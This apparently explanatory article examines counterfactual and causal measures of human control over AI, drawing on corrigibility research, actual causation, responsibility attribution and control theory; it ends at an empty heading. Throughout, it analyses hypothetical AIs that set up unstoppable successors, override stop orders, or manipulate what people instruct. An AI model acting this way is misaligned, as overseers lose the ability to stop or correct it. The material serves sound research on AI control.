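# Counterfactual measures of human control: do outcomes depend on what people choose?

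## Why obeying a command is not the same as being under control

Counterfactual measures of human control are ways to judge how much people control an AI system by asking what would have happened if they had chosen differently. People had some control over the result if another choice would have changed it, but none if it would have been the same whatever they chose, even if the system responded to them promptly. The idea draws on the theory of causation, and in AI safety it is relevant to corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them.

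An AI can obey a command that has no effect on the outcome, so checking for obedience isn't enough to test human control, even if it looks easier. Suppose an AI running a project for a company sets up a successor with the same task, the same access and no off switch. Someone later tells the first AI to stop, and it stops at once. The successor finishes the work, so the order made no difference to whether the project got done.

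Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the notion, listed four things that an AI must do at the least to count as corrigible:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
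4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. It may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

The AI with the successor clearly breaks the criterion on new agents. It tolerates being turned off if "the system" means only the original program, but not if the phrase also covers everything that program started. It deceived people if it hid the successor, but whether it did is less clear if it recorded the successor in a log that nobody read. The repair criterion doesn't apply, since no safety measure has broken.

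Narrower statements of the problem omit the criterion that this AI fails. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents the broad list alongside a version from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing. An AI with a successor can meet these conditions. Other recent papers keep the broader requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) includes corrigibility in any new agents among its desiderata, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally constrains the action of spawning another agent.

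### How an AI ends up with work that nobody can stop

This failure can happen even if the AI isn't trying to survive. Soares and colleagues showed that utility indifference, a natural method for making an AI neutral about its own shutdown, can produce it too. The method gives the AI one score for normal operation and another for when someone presses the shutdown button. It then adds a correction to the shutdown score, so that the AI expects the same total either way and has nothing to gain by blocking the button. The correction equals the normal score the AI expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown score it expects if somebody does.

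Their example is an AI writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that halts the machines on command takes slightly longer to write, so, with made-up numbers, the project scores 99 with it and 100 without it. If someone presses the button, machines that halt score 0 and machines that keep going score −1,000. The correction for the unstoppable machines is then 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which brings their total after a press to 100. The correction for the stoppable machines is 99, which brings their total to 99. The AI therefore writes the unstoppable version, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million, because the correction cancels the penalty in full. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI will not give up any amount of normal score to keep its machinery responsive to shutdown.

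Even with ordinary software, an agent can obey a command to stop while work it started continues. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that the agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs on its own. Stopping the agent can even trigger a new task, if a program is set to begin one when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu proposes recording everything that each agent starts, cancelling all of it, and having an independent verifier look for running processes, pending tasks and live access permissions. Even then, a shutdown may not undo changes that the agent has already made to somebody else's system.

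Tests and laws often look only at the agent itself. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an AI agent runs a series of harmless commands on a remote computer and is told to halt after the first or second. It counts as having stopped if it issues no further commands. That is a fair test of compliance, but an agent could pass it even if its first command had launched a long background job that was still running. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe halt. Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

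It also isn't obvious what a complete stop would be. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that has half finished a building. Halting every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would require parts of the AI to stay active for hours or days. Someone has to decide which result "stop" refers to before anyone can check whether the command caused it.

### Seeing, changing and imagining

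Making "the order made no difference" precise takes a model of what depends on what. A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Background conditions enter from outside, with probabilities. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden:

- It rains on 30% of days.
- The sprinkler is on whenever it is not raining, and off otherwise.
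- The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and not otherwise.

There are three ways to ask about the grass when the sprinkler is off, and each has a different answer in this small model.

Someone sees that the sprinkler in a garden is off. This sprinkler is off only when it rains, and rain makes the grass green, so the grass will be green with probability 100%.

Suppose instead that someone turns the sprinkler off, whatever the weather. This is an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention overrides the normal equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Here we replace the sprinkler's equation with "the sprinkler is off", written do(sprinkler = off). We can no longer infer anything about the weather from the sprinkler. The grass turns green only if it rains, which has a probability of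 30%.

Last, suppose the sprinkler was on yesterday and the grass turned green. Would the grass have turned green if the sprinkler had been off? Answering this counterfactual question takes three steps. First, we update the background using what actually happened. The sprinkler was on, so it was not raining. Second, we intervene to switch the sprinkler off. Third, we work through the remaining equations. With no rain and no sprinkler, the probability of green grass is 0%.

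Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. No amount of observational data alone can show what an intervention would do. A shop's sales records don't show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because conditions may have been different when prices rose before. Experiments cannot answer every counterfactual question either, because nobody can observe how the patients who took a drug would have fared without it.

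An AI can appear to obey people without being under their control. Suppose a log shows that a project ended every time someone told the AI to "stop". The instruction may have ended it. But people may also tend to say "stop" when the work is nearly finished, in which case saying it earlier would have had no effect and they did not control when the project ended. Both explanations fit the log, so we can't tell from it alone whether people had control.

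Building a causal model still takes judgement. The modeller picks the variables and has to know the equations, and Hammond and colleagues concede that the exact relationships counterfactuals need are often hard to determine in practice. For shutdown, it matters a lot whether the model separates the AI's decision to comply from whether it has shut down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the AI's early decision D1, then the person's request H, then the AI's decision D2 on whether to comply, then S, which records whether the AI has shut down *together with any subagents*, and finally U, how good the result is for the person. Keeping D2 and S separate makes it possible to represent an AI that complies at D2 after its decision at D1 has already made shutdown impossible.

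Under one definition, an AI is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H is the human's request, S is the outcome, and 0 stands for shutdown. This means that if the request is set to "shut down", by whatever means, a full shutdown is certain to follow. Obedience is one part of a stricter standard, shutdown instructability. The "do" matters because an AI could meet a weaker condition, that it never in fact ignores a request, by preventing anyone from making one.

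Interventions also help in the building site example. Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's variant of utility indifference, which drops the correction. It adds the normal score the AI would get under do(H = continue) to the shutdown score it would get under do(H = stop). With the numbers above, the unstoppable machines now score 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the stoppable ones score 99 + 0 = 99, so the AI writes the software that halts. The AI still has no incentive to keep the person properly informed.

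### Which choice, and which result

"What people choose" can mean at least three things: an instruction, a policy or values. An instruction is what a person says on one occasion. A policy is the rule for how they would respond in each situation they might face, for example "say stop if costs pass a million". *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a policy as a collection of decision rules, each of which maps the information available at a decision to the choice made there. Values are what the person wants. Values usually shape the policy, and the policy produces the instruction, but each can change without the others. For example, people misspeak, or change their minds but keep giving the old instruction out of habit.

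"Had they chosen differently" can be read in several ways, and whether the outcome would have changed can depend on the reading. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates changes made before the parties settle on their policies from changes made afterwards. In its example of a later change, someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's hiring system knowing, so the firm's hiring rule stays the same. Similarly, changing a single instruction at the last moment leaves an AI's earlier preparations in place. But if the person giving instructions adopts a new rule and the AI learns of it in time, the AI may prepare differently, perhaps by building its successor sooner. Carey and Everitt also model a change in values as a separate intervention from the change in behaviour that may follow it. For example, a user who disliked talking to a chatbot may come to like it, and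 may then let conversations run instead of ending them.

The other end of the relation can also be any of three things: the AI's state (running or halted), its policy (what it would do under each instruction, including those that nobody gives), or the outcome in the world, such as whether the project goes ahead. The halt test with the remote computer links an instruction to the AI's state. Asking whether people get what they want links values to the outcome. With three items on each side there are nine possible pairs, and anyone who proposes a measure of control has to specify which pair it links, because a system can do perfectly on one and fail on another.

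Suppose a person is equally likely to want a project stopped or continued. Nine times in ten they give the instruction that matches what they want, and one time in ten they give the opposite instruction. Out of 100 occasions, they want the project stopped and say "stop" on 45, want it continued and say "continue" on 45, want it stopped but say "continue" on 5, and want it continued but say "stop" on 5. The project continues unless something stops it. Six AI systems might stand between the person and the project.

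| System | What it does | Project after "stop" | Project after "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Follows the instruction | Stops | Continues |
| Successor-builder | Shuts itself down on "stop", having set up a successor | Continues | Continues |
| Preference-reader | Does what the person wants and ignores the instruction | Stops only if the person wants that | Stops only if the person wants that |
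| Persuader | Follows the instruction, having influenced what the person says | Stops | Continues |
| Blocker | Stays idle on "continue", would override "stop" | Continues | Continues |
| Inverter | Does the opposite of the instruction | Continues | Stops |

The persuader has brought the person to say "continue" 95 times in 100, whether they want the project continued or stopped, so the nine-in-ten match between what they want and what they say no longer holds. It responds to any given instruction exactly as the obedient system does, but it has also influenced which instruction the person gives. Whether such influence amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

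The blocker differs from the obedient system only in what it would do if the person did not say "continue". When the person says "continue", the project continues under both systems, so an observer could not tell from a record of those occasions which one was in charge. The preference-reader acts differently from the obedient system only on the 10 occasions when the person says the opposite of what they want. The inverter resembles, in simpler form, a policy in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example that first manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says.

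## Was the human choice a cause of the outcome?

Lawyers often use the but-for test to decide whether one event caused another. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened under do(X = x′) for some other value x′. We apply the test to the six systems by taking an occasion on which the person said "continue", changing the instruction to "stop", and leaving the rest of the model alone.

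If the person had said "stop" instead of "continue", the project would have stopped with the obedient system and the persuader, so "continue" was a but-for cause of the project continuing. With the inverter, the instruction was a but-for cause of the opposite of what the person asked for. With the successor-builder, the blocker and the preference-reader, changing the instruction would have made no difference.

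So the test exposes the successor-builder, but it is less effective with the persuader, because intervening on the instruction replaces the equation through which the persuader acts. Detecting the persuader requires a second test that treats the persuader's influence as the candidate cause. That influence raises the number of times the person says "continue" from 50 in 100 to 95, so on at least 45 occasions they would have said "stop" without it.

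### Backups and joint causes

The but-for test is also known to miss causes when something else would have produced the same result. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the standard examples, including one in which an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down, which makes this a case of overdetermination. The forest would have burned without the match or without the lightning, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

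In the other example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though her rock broke the bottle. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can.

Both patterns occur when people supervise an AI. Suppose two supervisors tell an obedient system to stop, and one order would have been enough. Neither order was a but-for cause of the halt, but people still had control over it, because changing both orders would have changed the result. We miss this if we test the orders one at a time. The successor-builder is a case of preemption. When the person says "continue", the first AI does the work and the successor is a backup, like Billy's rock.

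Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation to handle such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest of their three. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they *actually had* and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
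- **AC3.** The event has no superfluous parts. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

If the set in AC2 is empty, the condition reduces to the but-for test. The two earlier versions let us set other variables to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and then needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. The 2015 version lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock hits it. In the forest example, neither the match nor the lightning is decisive alone, whatever we hold fixed, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The same is true of the two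 supervisors.

### A cause that could not have changed anything

We can model the blocker case with three variables. H is the person's instruction. B is the blocker's action, which is to override if H = stop and stay idle otherwise. P is whether the project continues, which it does if H = continue or B = override. In the case we want to judge, the person says "continue", the blocker stays idle and the project continues.

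AC1 holds because the instruction and the outcome both happened. AC2 holds because the project stops under do(H = stop, B = idle), which changes the instruction while keeping B at its actual value, idle. AC3 holds because a single event has no parts to drop. The instruction "continue" is therefore an actual cause of the project continuing. But under do(H = stop) alone, the blocker overrides the instruction and the project still continues.

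| System | But-for cause after "continue"? | Actual cause after "continue"? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Yes | Yes |
| Successor-builder | No | Yes |
| Preference-reader | No | No |
| Persuader | Yes | Yes |
| Blocker | No | Yes |
| Inverter | Yes (the project stops) | Yes (the project stops) |

One might object that the verdict on the blocker depends on an absurd scenario, in which the person says "stop" and the blocker fails to block. Halpern discusses a similar problem, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim dies without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. Halpern's remedy, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal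 than the actual one. By that rule, "continue" is no longer a cause under the blocker.

But if we exclude the scenario with the idle blocker as abnormal, it's hard to see why we should keep the one we used to show that Suzy broke the bottle. In that scenario Billy throws and misses, which, as Chockler and Halpern point out in *Responsibility and Blame*, contradicts the assumption that his aim is perfect. One could say that even perfect throwers sometimes miss, but software sometimes fails too. Whether the person caused the outcome would then depend on how reliable the blocker is.

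Whether a choice counts as a cause can also depend on the system's internal design. Suppose the person says "stop" to the successor-builder and the successor takes over. If the successor starts because the first AI has gone quiet, "stop" was not a cause of the project continuing. If it starts because it reads the same instruction, "stop" was a cause, because if we hold the first AI at its actual value, halted, and change "stop" to "continue", neither AI does the work. A user would see no difference between the two designs. In a parallel example from Halpern, an engineer switches a train to another track and it still arrives. Whether the switch caused the arrival depends on whether the model has one variable for the track or a separate one for each track, and Halpern again appeals to normality.

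Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and people are still proposing new ones. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) sets aside intuitions about examples and derives a definition from the role of causal claims in communicating and learning a causal model. Its verdicts are almost identical to those of Beckers's earlier definitions, so intuitions about the examples may be less arbitrary than they seem.

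### Degrees of responsibility

The trouble may be that "cause" is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern replace it with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that isn't a cause gets 0. Their measure uses the original definition, which does allow imagined changes.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If the winner gets all the votes in an election with 1,001 voters, each has degree 1/501.

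The formula does not help much with the blocker. If the scenario in which the person says "stop" and the blocker is inactive is admissible, nothing else has to change, and the instruction gets degree 1, the same as under the obedient system. If it isn't admissible, we have to imagine one other change, that nobody installed the blocker, and the degree is 1/2. (Suzy's throw gets 1 or 1/2 for the same reason.) So a person who can change nothing scores at least half as much as a person with full control.

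A low degree of responsibility can be a sign of good engineering. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance, since a system that survives the failure of any one component has no component with degree 1. But someone who wants human control wants one component, the person, to be decisive, and backups that keep a project running when a part fails can also keep it running when that person tells it to stop.

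Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which also depends on what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10, which is his expected degree of responsibility before he fired. A supervisor who doesn't know whether there is a blocker behind the console is in a similar position.

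Another way to share out responsibility is to count only the risk that the agents could have avoided. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, take the probability of a bad outcome given what the agents did, subtract the lowest probability they could have achieved together, and divide the difference among them. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. When braking, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If both brake, they crash only when both fail to stop, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If neither brakes, they crash with probability 1, so the method divides 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 between them.

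The Shapley value divides the added risk among the agents by averaging what each agent's conduct adds over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the first car doesn't try to brake and the second does. The risk is then 0.6, which is 0.48 above the minimum. If only the second car doesn't try to brake, the risk is 0.2, and it rises by 0.8 if the first car doesn't try either. The first car's share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, or 0.64. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work.

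The same arithmetic gives two answers for the blocker. If we treat it as an agent that could have let a "stop" through, the person and the blocker together could have ended the project, so the whole outcome was avoidable and each gets 1/2. If we treat it as part of the machinery, nothing the person could do would have lowered the chance of the project continuing, so there is nothing to attribute and the person gets 0. For a measure of the person's *control*, 0 is surely the better answer, because the person has to deal with the blocker as it is, however it might have behaved.

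### Acting through someone else's choices

People usually affect the world through an AI's decisions, and sometimes the AI acts through theirs. The logicians Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor (2021) treat controllability as influenceability, meaning that one agent acts through the choices of another. Logicians of action have long used an operator for "sees to it that". Roughly, an agent sees to it that something happens if their choice guarantees it and it was not going to happen regardless. A simple way to express influence is to put one such operator inside another, as in "A sees to it that B sees to it that the project stops".

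A person with an obedient system can act through the AI to stop the project by saying "stop". They can't do this with the blocker, because the AI never stops the project. With the persuader, the AI acts through the person to keep the project going. The person still says "stop" 5 times in 100, so the persuader doesn't guarantee the outcome, but a definition that required certainty would miss an influence that works 95% of the time. A but-for test applied only to the instruction gives the same result for the persuader as for the obedient system, whereas the nested operators at least show who is acting through whom.

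Researchers can sometimes measure how much of a choice's effect passes through later choices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs to raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% probability of success. About 46% of the override's effect would have come through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and the other 54% through the patient's condition.

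The causal chain is harder to follow when several AI agents are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute cleanly. Asking people who caused the outcome won't settle the matter. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that people's judgements qualitatively follow the degree of responsibility. But in the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended harm, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human, even when the human was further back in the chain. One possible explanation is that people see humans as freer to refuse. If so, observers may say a person caused an outcome because they assume the person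 could have prevented it, and a measure of control should test that assumption.

### Responsible for what nobody could prevent

A blocker also appears in Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, which argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against him. Jones, for his own reasons, decides to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but everything happened as it would have if Black had not been there, so Frankfurt concluded that Jones is equally responsible in both cases. He adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could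 take Black's place.

Frankfurt's conclusion is about responsibility, so it doesn't show that the person behind a blocker is a controller, even though they chose freely and the project continued because they said so, without the override coming into play. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, accepts that Jones can be responsible but denies that he has control, by which Fischer means freedom to do otherwise. He writes that "you can be in charge without being in control". Fischer and Mark Ravizza later described a second kind of control, guidance control, which doesn't require alternatives, and kept the name "regulative control" for the kind that does.

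One practical reason to require live alternatives is that people want control over an AI mostly for the occasions when they disagree with what it is doing. Under the blocker, the person says "continue" on 50 of 100 occasions, and each time it is an actual cause of the outcome. Yet the person could not have stopped the project on any of the 100. Causing an outcome is therefore not enough for control over it, since a system could score high for causation while following instructions only when they agree with what it would enforce anyway.

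Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's argument even for responsibility. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that stories like his should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility needs alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes one objection, a dilemma about how Black knows when to act. He needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign determines the decision, it's doubtful that Jones is responsible, but if it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

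The dilemma doesn't apply to the blocker, because the blocker doesn't need a forecast. It overrides the word "stop" after someone says it, which is much easier than controlling what they decide. In that respect it is closer to another case in the encyclopedia, a driving-school car with two sets of controls. Sally steers right, as the instructor wants, but the instructor would have turned the car right if Sally had tried to go anywhere else.

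Another objection is that Jones did have a small alternative, since he could have failed to do the thing *on his own*. Fischer replies that this isn't enough, because Black would then be controlling Jones, who would not be deliberately doing anything different. The person behind the blocker has a better alternative than Jones. They can deliberately say "stop", which records their objection and exposes the blocker. We can fairly blame them for saying "continue" when they should have said "stop". But the project goes ahead either way, so they control only what they say and perhaps what other people find out. An organisation could use this arrangement to make someone answerable for outcomes they were never able to prevent.

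Recent formal work on responsibility mostly keeps the condition that Frankfurt rejected, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) even credits him with it. In that paper, agents could have done otherwise if they had a strategy that guaranteed the outcome would be prevented, whatever the other agents did. This is closer to control than actual causation is, but it can be too strict when applied to one person at a time. If two supervisors both order a project stopped and one order is enough, neither could have guaranteed that the project continued, so under this condition neither is responsible for its end.

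*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) applies the same idea to decisions that unfold in steps. A person is responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it at *some* point along the path to it. A person has no such strategy once a blocker is running, but they may have had one a week earlier, when they were deciding whether to switch it on.

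## Which outcomes could human input reach? Controllability in control theory

The but-for test covers one occasion and one alternative instruction. Engineers who design autopilots and heating systems ask more broadly which states a system could reach under some sequence of inputs. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The idea goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, and *Controllability Gramian Spectra of Random Networks* (2016) calls it a classical tool of systems theory.

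The simplest case is a linear system that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of n numbers describing the system at time t, and u(t) is the person's input at that time. The matrix A describes how the state would change without input, and the matrix B describes where the input enters.

After one step the state is Ax(0) + Bu(0), and after two it is A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1). The first term is what would have happened with no input, so the person's contribution after two steps is a combination of the columns of B and AB. After n steps it is a combination of the columns of B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and further steps add no new directions. If these columns point in n independent directions, the right inputs can bring the system to any state. The number of independent directions is called the rank, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language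 Model* (2025) states that the system is controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

### Two projects that differ in where the input enters

Suppose two numbers describe a project: the work done so far and the weekly pace. With A = [[1,1],[0,1]], the work done grows by the pace every week, and the pace stays the same unless somebody changes it.

In the first version, the person can change the pace, so B = (0,1). Then AB = (1,1), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2 and every state is reachable. Suppose no work is done yet, the pace is 5, and the person wants the project to end with 7 units done and a pace of 0. They lower the pace by 3 in the first week and by 2 in the second. The work done goes from 0 to 5 to 7, and the pace goes from 5 to 2 to 0.

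In the second version, the person can add or remove finished work but can't change the pace, so B = (1,0). Then AB = (1,0) as well, so the rank is 1, and the pace stays at 5 whatever the person does. Like someone facing a successor that no human input affects, they can undo the work every week but can't stop more from being done.

The rank test shows this from the equations, without anyone giving an order and watching what happens. But the equations have to include the successor. If the modeller leaves out the pace and keeps only the work done, the second project has one variable, which the person can set to any value, so the project passes the test.

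People often care about a particular result rather than the whole state. Engineers write the result as y = Cx, where C picks out what matters, and call the system output controllable if inputs can bring y to any value. The rank test is the same but uses the matrix [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B], whose rank must equal the number of results in y. The second project passes if the result is the work done and fails if it is the pace. Passing shows only that inputs can bring the result to a value, not that it will stay there. The person can bring the work done to 7 in the first week, but it will be 12 a week later unless they remove 5 units, and they must do this every week to keep it at 7.

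### What a reachable state costs

The rank test gives a yes or a no. To find out how hard a state is to reach, engineers add up the squares of the inputs and call the total energy. They then compute a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᵀ⁻¹B)(Aᵀ⁻¹B)ᵀ

In the exponents, T is the number of steps allowed; elsewhere, a raised T turns a column into a row. The minimum energy needed to move the system from zero to a target state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) describes the states reachable with at most one unit of energy as an ellipsoid, long in the directions that take little energy to move in and thin in those that take a lot.

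In the first project, suppose the person starts from a standstill and wants to finish 10 units of work with the pace back at zero. If they have two weeks, they must raise the pace by 10 and then lower it by 10, which takes a control effort of 10² + 10² = 200. If they have ten weeks, the minimum effort is about 1.2. The target is reachable by either deadline, but reaching it in two weeks takes about 165 times as much effort.

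Large systems can be far harder to steer. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) describes networks that pass the rank test although the energy needed to steer them grows exponentially with their size. Because energy is limited, some of their states can't be reached in practice. The paper uses the smallest eigenvalue of a network's Gramian as its measure, which reflects the energy needed in the hardest direction, while other measures reflect the average energy needed. If we read "energy" loosely as a supervisor's time, money and attention, the worst case seems the better guide to human control, because an AI could make everyday adjustments very easy and shutdown very hard and still score well on an average measure.

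### Seeing what needs steering

In the example where the person stopped the project at 7, they knew that its pace was 5. If they had believed it was 3, they would have raised it by 1 in the first week and lowered it by 4 in the second, expecting the project to stop at 7. It would instead have reached 11 and still had a pace of 2. The system would have been just as controllable, but the person would have chosen their changes based on the wrong pace.

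A system is observable if its state can be determined from its outputs and known inputs. The test resembles the one for controllability and requires the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ to have rank n. The rank is 2 for someone who sees only the work done, because they can calculate the pace from two successive readings. It is 1 if they see only the pace, since they can never find out how much work there was at the start.

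A person needs less information to use a good off switch, because it stops everything from any state. But they still have to know there is something to switch off. A successor might obey every instruction it receives and still escape control because nobody knows it exists.

### Some input exists

Controllability requires only that some input would produce the outcome, not that people could find that input. An AI that ignores "stop" but halts when someone types a certain string of twenty random letters would be controllable in this sense. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so people would almost certainly never find the right one by guessing.

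The person may also know the input but not want to use it, for instance if the only command that ends the project also deletes the company's records. Or they may not have enough time. In the first project, the input takes a week to affect the pace and another week to affect the work done, so the person can't change next week's total.

With the instruction as the input, only three of the six test systems pass the reachability test: the obedient system, the persuader and the inverter. The same three pass the but-for test. The inverter passes because the definition of reachability doesn't require the result to match the instruction. Empowerment goes further by measuring how many different results a person's inputs can reliably bring about, and attainable utility does so by measuring how well the person could achieve a given goal.

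### Having enough responses

A person may also have too few inputs for the number of things that can go wrong. This is the subject of the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Variety is the number of different possibilities, here on a logarithmic scale, so that eight possibilities make 3 bits and two make 1 bit. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as

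V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses, E for the results that matter, and K for whatever the system absorbs passively.

Suppose a project can go wrong in eight ways (3 bits), each needing a different correction, and the supervisor has only two responses (1 bit). Without passive absorption, the results must vary by at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so the project can end in at least four different ways however well the supervisor chooses. If slack in the schedule absorbs 1 bit, it can still end in at least two.

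The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different results. A working stop button breaks that assumption because it halts the project no matter what went wrong. Two responses, "stop" and "continue", can therefore be enough to end a project but far too few to keep it on course. A supervisor with only those two may have to give up the project every time they want to correct it.

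### In control without controlling the AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control when they can set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The definition includes a counterfactual condition, which excludes goals that would have been met without any action. Someone who wants the sun to rise will get their wish, for example, but doesn't control the sunrise. Achieving a goal by chance doesn't count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

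They list four requirements:

1. The person or group can set goals, and change them when they fail or stop making sense.
2. They have a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
3. Their system has requisite variety.
4. The goals of its parts fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

The second and third come from cybernetics and control theory. Chin and colleagues also keep a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. They add a distinction between what a system can do (intrinsic variety) and what it will do (effective variety). For example, a heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that never lets it run at full power. By their reading of Ashby's law, only effective variety counts, so the AI with the secret twenty-letter command would fail.

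They reject the engineer's picture of control as making an output behave by manipulating an input. A government or a schoolteacher can be in control without the physical levers found in a power plant. A thermostat's goal also comes from outside, whereas people have to choose their own goals, and losing the ability to choose is one way to lose control. Power over things isn't enough either, since a farmer with a great harvest goes hungry if he can't cook.

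This is why they think people can stay in control without controlling the AI. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. A delivery company sets routes and bonuses without steering its trucks, and it can send another truck if one crashes. In the same way, people might keep their food supply, courts and elections working even if nobody could dictate what a particular AI does. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

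The argument works best when the AI is one disturbance among many and human institutions can absorb it. Chin and colleagues accept that if an AI could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over our own systems would be enough.

Tying control to the goals people set can also miss a loss of control. Suppose an AI blocks most of what someone might want, and they gradually give up every goal it would block. They now set only plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues treat a conflict with a person's higher-level goals as a loss of control, so they can reply that the new goals may conflict with those. But this reply fails if the higher-level goals have changed too. Kalman's definition avoids the problem because it counts every state, including those that nobody wants any more.

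### Testing language and image models

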